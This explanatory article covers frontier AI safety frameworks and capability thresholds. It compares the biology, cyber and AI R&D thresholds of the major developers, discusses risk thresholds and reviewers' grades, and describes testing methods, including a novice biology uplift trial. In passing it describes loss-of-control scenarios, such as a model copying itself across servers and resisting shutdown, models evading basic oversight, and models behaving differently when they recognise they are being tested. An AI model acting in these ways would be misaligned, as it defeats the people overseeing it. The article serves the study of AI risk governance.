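# Whether capability thresholds can separate dangerous from safe frontier AI development

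## What a capability threshold is and where the idea came from

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer treats a model as dangerous unless stronger safeguards are in place. One example is the ability to guide a person with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable AI models set such thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will test models for severe risks and respond to those risks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one.

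A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), a set of voluntary promises by sixteen companies, applies to systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition excludes a chess program, however well it plays. Generality makes frontier models hard to manage because developers can predict that the next model will be better overall, but not which particular skills it will have. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as accelerating to supersonic speed.

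The frameworks mostly concern extreme harms. Anthropic (2023) limited its first policy to devastation that a model directly causes, that would not have happened without the model, and that is on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets nearly the same bar but counts grave injuries as well as deaths. Anthropic handles bias and misinformation through other policies.

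Four kinds of harm recur. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the threats each company covers:

- **Biological and chemical weapons** appear in eleven of the twelve frameworks. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those would want to. The worry is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser and give the knowledge to anyone who asks.
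- **Cyberattacks** appear in ten. Here the concern is a model that automates attacks or makes them more effective, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Runaway AI research** appears in six. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) warned that a model able to do AI research entirely by itself "could set off an intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.
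- **Loss of control** goes by several names, including misalignment and autonomous replication. A typical scenario is a model that copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running, while people try and fail to shut it down.

### How an if-then commitment works

A threshold has an effect only when a company attaches a response to it. This makes it an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going further". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example about weapons of mass destruction in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

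In the example, a person with a college education but no relevant expertise wants to build and release such a weapon, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The "if" is a model whose advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Nobody can run that experiment, so the company uses easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a useful adviser. If a model does well, the company can choose to respond then, without waiting for proof that its advice would work.

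The "then" sets two requirements. First, the company may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice. To check this, it can have a specialist team attack the safeguards, and accept them only if the team fails. Second, the company must store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A company that cannot meet both requirements should neither release nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. Work can resume when the safeguards are ready.

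"Dangerous" here means dangerous under the safeguards a company has now. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a threshold in similar terms, as a level of capability, specified in advance, that signals both a meaningful increase in risk if safeguards stay the same and a need to upgrade them. Under that version of the policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

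### From one policy to twelve

Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an evaluations team that later became METR, developed the idea in 2023 at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists what a good policy should contain: the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed at present, the tests for early warning signs, the response if capabilities get ahead of protections, and a way for outsiders to check that the company keeps its commitments. "Scaling" here means increasing a model's capabilities, whether through more computing power or better methods.

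Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on September 19, 2023, with advice from ARC Evals. The policy centered on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous biological materials. An ASL-1 model clearly poses no risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic gave a chess program and a 2018 language model as examples. An ASL-2 model might provide some weapons-related information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its current model at the time, at this level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act and replicate on its own. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

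That gap shows where the comparison with biosafety breaks down, as Anthropic acknowledged. The highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that already exist and that scientists can study. The higher AI Safety Levels covered systems that nobody had built. Anthropic was therefore setting precautions for hazards it could describe only in outline, and it called this "building the airplane while flying it". To keep the scheme from falling behind the technology, it promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its capabilities outstripped its ability to comply with the safety measures for the relevant level. (Anthropic dropped this pause commitment in February 2026.)

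OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a framework that rated models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. Both decisions therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked as well as on the model's capabilities. OpenAI also described its levels as speculative.

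Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) explained that the company would identify how a model could cause severe harm, then set a "Critical Capability Level" at the minimum ability a model would need to play a role in causing that harm. Early warning tests would alert the company as a model approached that level. The planned response was less specific than in the other two frameworks. Google DeepMind promised a plan that weighed benefits against risks but, as the Carnegie Endowment paper pointed out, did not yet specify which safeguards would apply at each level.

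Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, thresholds became something close to an industry norm. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The frameworks would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. The companies also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model.

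Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, and not all twenty delivered. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published no framework, among them Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count as full frameworks. For the twelve that did publish, METR identified nine common elements:

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks (of 12) |
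|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it would stop a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it would stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that aims to bring out the most a model can do | 7 |
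| Timing of tests | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

Every company promises some safeguards for released models and some oversight. Fewer include the elements that turn a general safety policy into an if-then commitment. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds in METR's sense, and only six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count probably makes the frameworks look somewhat stronger than they are, because METR recorded whether each element was present and did not grade its strength. The approach has also begun to enter law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds.

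### Why developers wanted thresholds

In 2023, some people thought AI was close to being catastrophically dangerous and wanted a moratorium, while others thought it was far too early to worry. Both groups could accept a conditional promise. People who expected danger soon could expect the promise to bring strict safeguards soon, while those who expected it late or never could expect the promise to require little more than some testing. METR argued that under either view, a company would stop when tests revealed dangerous capabilities and continue when they did not.

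The two sides could therefore set aside the question of dates, but they still had to agree on what counts as dangerous, which safeguards would be enough, and whether to trust the tests. METR said its own argument holds only "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate". Karnofsky conceded that the compromise would not satisfy everyone. Tests can probably never fully rule out a dangerous ability, so people who believe the risks are huge and imminent may find any such framework too permissive. It may also fail to satisfy people who doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a new technology in advance.

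Thresholds also help companies plan. A company that expects to reach one in two years knows roughly when its security has to be ready and can hire accordingly. Amodei reported that several Anthropic teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3, and he advised other companies to delay training and products when they miss safety deadlines. He also called written policies a prototype for regulation, since they would give governments something tested to build on. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient on their own.

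### Four conditions for a threshold to work

The claim is that a capability threshold separates models a company can safely develop under its current safeguards from models it cannot. Nobody involved claimed that a model just below a threshold is harmless, or that one just above it must never exist. For the claim to be true, four conditions have to hold.

Using a capability threshold to separate dangerous models from safe ones assumes that danger depends mainly on what a model can do, but other things also affect how much harm follows. The Carnegie Endowment paper gives the example of DNA synthesis. If suppliers restricted access tightly enough, even expert advice might not be enough to produce a biological weapon. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) emphasizes developers' choices, such as the safeguards they install and how carefully they train a model. If factors like these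 vary a lot between equally capable models, capability alone will be a poor guide to which are dangerous.

**(b) Danger rises steeply near the threshold, or the threshold is useful even if danger rises gradually.** If a small gain in ability takes a model from useless to decisive for a would-be attacker, there is a natural place for the threshold, and the main task is to find it. If danger grows gradually, two models on either side of the threshold may be almost equally dangerous. Its exact position is then partly a matter of convention, and the case for it rests on the practical value of having an agreed point at which to act.

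**(c) The company can detect a crossing in time.** "In time" means early enough to put safeguards in place before anyone can steal or misuse the model. Testers may miss an ability because they used the wrong prompts or tools, and a model can improve between rounds of tests. Making the tests more sensitive could lead to constant false alarms, which METR also worried about.

**(d) The company acts when a model crosses the threshold.** Keeping this commitment can be expensive, because a model capable enough to trigger it is likely to be commercially valuable. METR's 2023 proposal described the risk that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. It suggested that companies might include an exception for that case, provided they told their employees, their boards and the authorities that they were using it and that their own scaling was no longer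 safe.

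## How a threat is turned into a written threshold

A company that writes a capability threshold starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause a particular harm and by what steps. The company looks for the step that stops those people today, works out what a model would have to do to get them past it, and describes that ability in words. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the successor to Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, still sets its Critical Capability Levels this way.

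For someone with a science degree but no specialist training, the obstacle to carrying out a biological attack is the lack of expert advice. Anthropic turns this threat into a threshold, which an AI system reaches if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

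Anthropic has a second threshold for a different attacker, a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates. Such a team already has the basic knowledge but, in Anthropic's threat model, lacks one of the few hundred world-leading specialists who could help it develop a new weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for such a specialist all the way from designing the agent to spreading it. The threshold covers only weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

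A shortage of labor can limit cyberattacks. Skilled attackers already exist, but each can work on only so many targets at once. OpenAI therefore sets its lower cyber threshold at a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The worry is that automation would multiply the attacks people already carry out and so upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

The threat from automated AI research doesn't require an attacker. A shortage of skilled researchers limits how fast AI improves, and a model that replaced them or greatly sped up their work would loosen that limit. OpenAI fears that new abilities would then appear faster than its oversight could find and manage the risks. Anthropic adds that all the other threats on its list could develop very quickly as a result.

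### The current wording at three companies

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, and Google's is at version 3.1, published on April 17, 2026. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented new pathways.

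That version was still in use in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that the model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, repeats the April 2025 conditions almost word for word. But two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had promised to change the framework to better reflect future models and the settings in which they operate.

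The table paraphrases the thresholds for the three domains that most frameworks share. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about, and "hardened" means well protected. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | **Non-novel weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. **Novel weapons:** substitutes for scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team can develop and use a new weapon. | **High:** gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human. | **CBRN uplift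 level 1:** gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. |
| Cyber | None. | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. **Critical:** develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without a human, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. | **Cyber uplift level 1:** gives sufficient uplift with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale. |
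| AI R&D | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress runs at double its usual rate for reasons that likely relate to automation. | **High:** has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. | **Acceleration level 1:** has helped to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. **Automation level 1:** can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. |

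In biology, the first Anthropic threshold and OpenAI's High level describe much the same situation, in which a model's help enables a beginner to produce a known kind of weapon. Their upper levels differ. OpenAI's covers a model that helps an expert create a new kind of threat, or one that needs no human in the laboratory. Anthropic's covers a model that helps a capable team that lacks a top specialist. Google has a single severe level for all four kinds of weapon and does not separate known threats from novel ones. In April 2026 it added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm.

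The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best models of 2023, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. The baseline is fixed in the past because, if a company compared each model with the one before, every step might look small, and a long series of them could end at a very dangerous model without any step crossing the threshold.

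Timing matters most for AI R&D thresholds. A model reaches Google's acceleration level once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up, so on a literal reading Google can identify the crossing only afterwards. OpenAI counts either the superhuman research agent, which it calls a "leading indicator", or the fivefold speedup, which it calls a "lagging indicator". Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes or expects, so it can act before the acceleration arrives if it forecasts well.

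### Which words carry the vagueness

Most of these thresholds depend on an adverb or adjective that nobody has defined. Anthropic's biology threshold uses "significantly", OpenAI's uses "meaningful" and Google's uses "severe scale". OpenAI gives figures for severe harm, but not for how much help a novice must receive before the threshold is met.

Suppose a novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of building a working weapon alone and a 1 in 200 chance with a model's help. That help sounds significant because it makes success five times as likely, but it sounds insignificant when the novice still has a 99.5 percent chance of failure. Two honest assessors could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the threshold's wording would not settle the matter.

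The cyber thresholds also use vague terms. OpenAI's High level requires attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and its Critical level requires exploits in "many" critical systems. It is unclear whether a model that could break into three such systems would qualify. Still, these thresholds are easier to apply than one about what an unidentified novice might achieve, because they describe things that testers can watch a model do, such as developing a working exploit without human help.

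The companies define their thresholds most exactly for AI R&D, probably because this research happens in their own offices, where they can measure it. They cannot observe terrorists trying out their models in the same way. Google does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into this kind of research than it does, so it may use evidence about its own acceleration as well as tests.

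Anthropic's version, which contains the most arithmetic, defines "double the rate of progress" as achieving in one year what would normally take two. If a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, its "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Doubling its rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for a scaleup of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results.

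A doubling in the pace of progress must meet several conditions to cross Anthropic's threshold. The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and also twice the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly and substantially explain the change. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The test therefore depends on several judgments as well as a number, and Anthropic, which has revised it twice since February, concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

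The other way a model can reach Anthropic's threshold is by being able to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. Google's automation level refers to "any team" of researchers, which presumably means every team but could also mean at least one. The numerical thresholds differ too. If automation tripled the pace of progress, a company could meet Anthropic's acceleration test but still be well short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. Google's acceleration level uses the word "substantially" instead of a multiple.

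### Domains that a framework leaves out

Thresholds cover only the dangers that a framework includes. The clearest example of an omission is Anthropic's policy, which has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic does not explain the omission there. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Ten of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover cyberattacks. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards during development because of Astra's hacking ability. An Anthropic model with the same ability would cross no cyber threshold, although the ability could still count as evidence under another heading.

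OpenAI is more open about how it chooses. It tracks a domain only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach OpenAI's bar for deaths, injuries or economic damage.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with tools available in, for example, 2021.
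- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

A risk must be measurable to have a threshold, so a missing domain may reflect poor tests rather than low risk. OpenAI keeps a second list, called "Research Categories", for dangers that are real but hard to test for. It includes a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, because OpenAI considers the threat models there too immature for full tracking. The list also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and an attacker would also need fissile material and specialized equipment, so OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. Anthropic's weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, while Google's single threshold also covers nuclear and radiological ones.

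OpenAI and Google differ on whether to set a threshold for persuasion. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for content strong enough to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their interests. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version, saying that its risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but denied that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". Google has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", covering models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. It labels the threshold exploratory and says that research is at an early stage.

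Dangers from the model itself, as opposed to its users, fit the format least well. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies to systems that a company relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends partly on the company using it. The same model could cross it at a developer that lets it write and review most of the code, but not at one that uses it only to answer questions. Anthropic acknowledges this by heading the column "Capability or usage threshold". Google's corresponding level is closer to a test of ability alone. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

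### Thresholds stated as outcomes or test scores

Some companies have tried to reduce the vagueness by describing something more concrete than an ability. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, attaches a threat scenario to it, and lists examples of the abilities that would enable it. One of its cyber outcomes, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, with every system patched and multi-factor logins in place.

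This makes the threat model visible, so an outsider can dispute a particular step in it. It also describes the target more specifically than "reasonably hardened" does. But someone still has to judge whether the model would bring about the described outcome. That is hard to predict, and for biological weapons no company can run the experiment.

A threshold defined by a test score avoids that judgment, because anyone with access to the model and the test can check it. The experience of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, suggests why companies may be wary of such thresholds. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber tests, and the final framework in August no longer included them. Stelling and colleagues report these events but don't establish why xAI removed the thresholds, and there can be good reasons to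 do so. The episode does show that a precise threshold, unlike a word such as "significantly", lets outsiders check a company's conduct against it.

Fixed scores also have a technical weakness, because tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI had to build a new version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. A model could easily have crossed a threshold tied to the old test, and it would have been hard to tell what that meant. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024. It said that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or lead to too much caution, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

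### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All these thresholds describe what a model can do, or what would happen if it did those things. A company could instead limit how much harm it is willing to risk, such as by capping the likelihood of a given amount of damage. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung call this a risk threshold in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024).

A simple calculation connects the two. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose that people make 20 attempts a year to carry out a certain kind of attack with a model's help, and that each success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths per year are then:

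attempts per year × chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose a company sets a risk threshold of 500 expected deaths a year and assumes 20 attempts a year, with 10,000 deaths per successful attack. The highest acceptable chance of success is then 500 ÷ (20 × 10,000), or 0.25 percent. This sets the capability threshold: a model is too dangerous without further safeguards if its help gives an attacker more than a 0.25 percent chance. With only 5 attempts a year, the same limit on deaths would allow a 1 percent chance. The capability threshold is now four times higher, although neither the model nor the company's tolerance for harm has changed.

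The calculation can also include safeguards. Suppose a model gives attackers a 2.5 percent chance of success, ten times the limit in the first case. If filters block nine out of ten attempts, only 2 of the 20 go ahead with the model's help, and expected deaths from them are 2 × 0.025 × 10,000, which is again 500. The model has crossed the capability threshold but, with its safeguards, is exactly at the risk threshold. This is why crossing a capability threshold usually leads to a requirement for safeguards rather than a ban.

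The result also depends on whether the limit applies to total harm or only to the harm that the model adds, a choice that a capability threshold can hide. If attackers would have a 0.1 percent chance of success without any AI, the 20 attempts would already cause 200 expected deaths a year. A limit of 500 on the total would still set the threshold at 0.25 percent, but a limit of 500 on the deaths that the model adds would set it at 0.35 percent. OpenAI's "counterfactual assistance" and Google's "additional expected harm" both refer to added harm.

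Google's thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation come close to being risk thresholds because they refer to expected harm, which is a probability multiplied by a size, as in the calculation. But they give no figure for the probability or the size, so they are as imprecise as capability thresholds.

Companies say they do not fill in the numbers because the inputs are too uncertain. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be needed. Google says that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI combines test results with what it calls holistic judgment.

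The invented example partly supports them. Suppose the company knows only that there will be between 5 and 20 attempts a year and that each success would kill between 1,000 and 100,000 people. The same limit of 500 deaths then puts the acceptable chance of success anywhere from 0.025 percent to 10 percent, a 400-fold range. Any single figure in that range would be more precise than the company's knowledge justifies. The company would also have to work out which test results correspond to a given chance of success, which adds uncertainty. The number of attempts may also rise as models make success more likely, so the two may not be independent.

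However, this argument does not cover the limit itself. A company may reasonably say that it does not know how many attempts there will be or how many deaths each success would cause. But the limit of 500 deaths is a choice about how much risk to accept, and the company can make that choice without knowing anything about attackers. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that does not state its tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which makes the tolerance hard for outsiders to scrutinize. An explicit tolerance would also make any later weakening visible. Instead of a number, they would accept a clearly described scenario that the company undertakes to avoid.

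Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies define risk thresholds as the principled basis for their decisions, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because these are easier to assess reliably. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. The frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds without defining risk thresholds.

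### How outside reviewers graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for the highest possible standard. A promise that a company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may consider" it. The criteria cover four areas, which have equal weight in the overall score. One researcher scored three of the areas, a second scored governance, and two others checked all the results for consistency.

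| Company | Analyzing risks and setting thresholds | Identifying risks | Governance | Treating risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 26% | 49% | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 32% | 35% | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 18% | 17% | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 27% | 23% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 22% | 12% | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 25% | 28% | 18% |
| Amazon | 16% | 11% | 21% | 23% | 18% |
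| xAI | 21% | 22% | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 11% | 14% | 23% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 18% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 5% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 8% |

The median overall score was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. In the area that covers thresholds, however, even such a company would score only 39 percent, the lowest of the four areas. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

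The reviewers also found that omitted domains are a problem across the industry. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 percent for explaining what they had left out. Cohere did say that it excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because, in its view, studies of those risks lack mature methods and clear threat models. No company scored above 10 percent for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed.

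It is easy to read too much into these percentages. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and it compares a field only a few years old with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. The scores also reflect what a framework contains, not how well the company chose its thresholds, so a company could score well with a threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. Rankings depend heavily on what reviewers count. Here Meta and Google DeepMind are almost level, at 21 and 20 percent, while AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers companies' wider safety work, gives Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

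Anthropic's leading score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. In version 3, Anthropic stopped listing the specific controls that future models would need, which it had come to find "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument, above each threshold, that the risk is contained. Under this approach, developers can adopt better methods as they appear, but outsiders will find compliance harder to judge. Anthropic notes that one developer's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

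## How a model is tested against a threshold

A company cannot watch real attackers try out its model, so it tests for dangerous abilities indirectly. Testers give the model substitute tasks and try to get its best performance on them. Specialists question the model, and researchers sometimes run trials with human participants. The company then combines the results to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

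Trials come closest to the real situation, but they can take months, so a company cannot run one for every version of a model. Quicker tests also take effort. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, it starts with a less demanding check, based partly on general benchmarks, and repeats the full assessment only if the model's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case that its risks were acceptable.

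### Proxy tasks and elicitation

A proxy task is one that testers can safely set and score, such as a question about growing cells, a software flaw to exploit or a small machine-learning project. A useful proxy measures something an attacker would need, so a poor score is good evidence that the model is below the threshold. In biology, a high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the attacker also has to obtain materials, do the lab work and notice when something has gone wrong. Proxies for cyberattacks are more realistic because attackers want a working exploit, although a practice target may lack the defenders a real one has.

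Biology tests of this kind were therefore most useful while models failed them, and models now mostly pass. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting.

A poor score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard enough to bring that ability out. A model may also fail because it had a badly worded prompt, no tools or too little time to reason. A model that refuses every question about weapons would score zero even if it could answer them. Elicitation is the effort to remove these obstacles. Google, for example, tries to give models enough computing power and suitable "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

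The result also depends on how many attempts the testers allow. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 10 percent of its attempts. Testers who allow one attempt per target will report a success rate of 10 percent. But an attacker can check whether an exploit works and, if it doesn't, ask for another. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

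Testers can never show that they have found the best way to use a model, and users may find a better one months after release. Google concedes that other people may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into its risk assessment, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

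### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field such as virology or network security work with the model and judge how much it would help an attacker. They can ask follow-up questions, catch advice that sounds right but would fail in practice, and pursue routes that no fixed list of questions includes, though their conclusion is still an opinion.

The specialists' own knowledge can also distort the result, because they know what to ask and which answers to ignore, and a beginner may not. Red-teaming is therefore a better test for Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which assumes a skilled team, than for its threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds. Researchers have to watch beginners use a model to learn what beginners can do with it.

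### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without a model and compares their performance. Most public studies of this kind in biology have tested written plans or searches for information. The few that involved laboratory work were short or had ten or fewer participants.

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger study between June and August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of their 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training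 in using AI models beforehand.

Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measure RNA. The researchers gave a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

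The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Dividing the AI group's rate by the other group's gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6 percent, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI from under 2 percent to about 17 percent. The result is compatible with AI having reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

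The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

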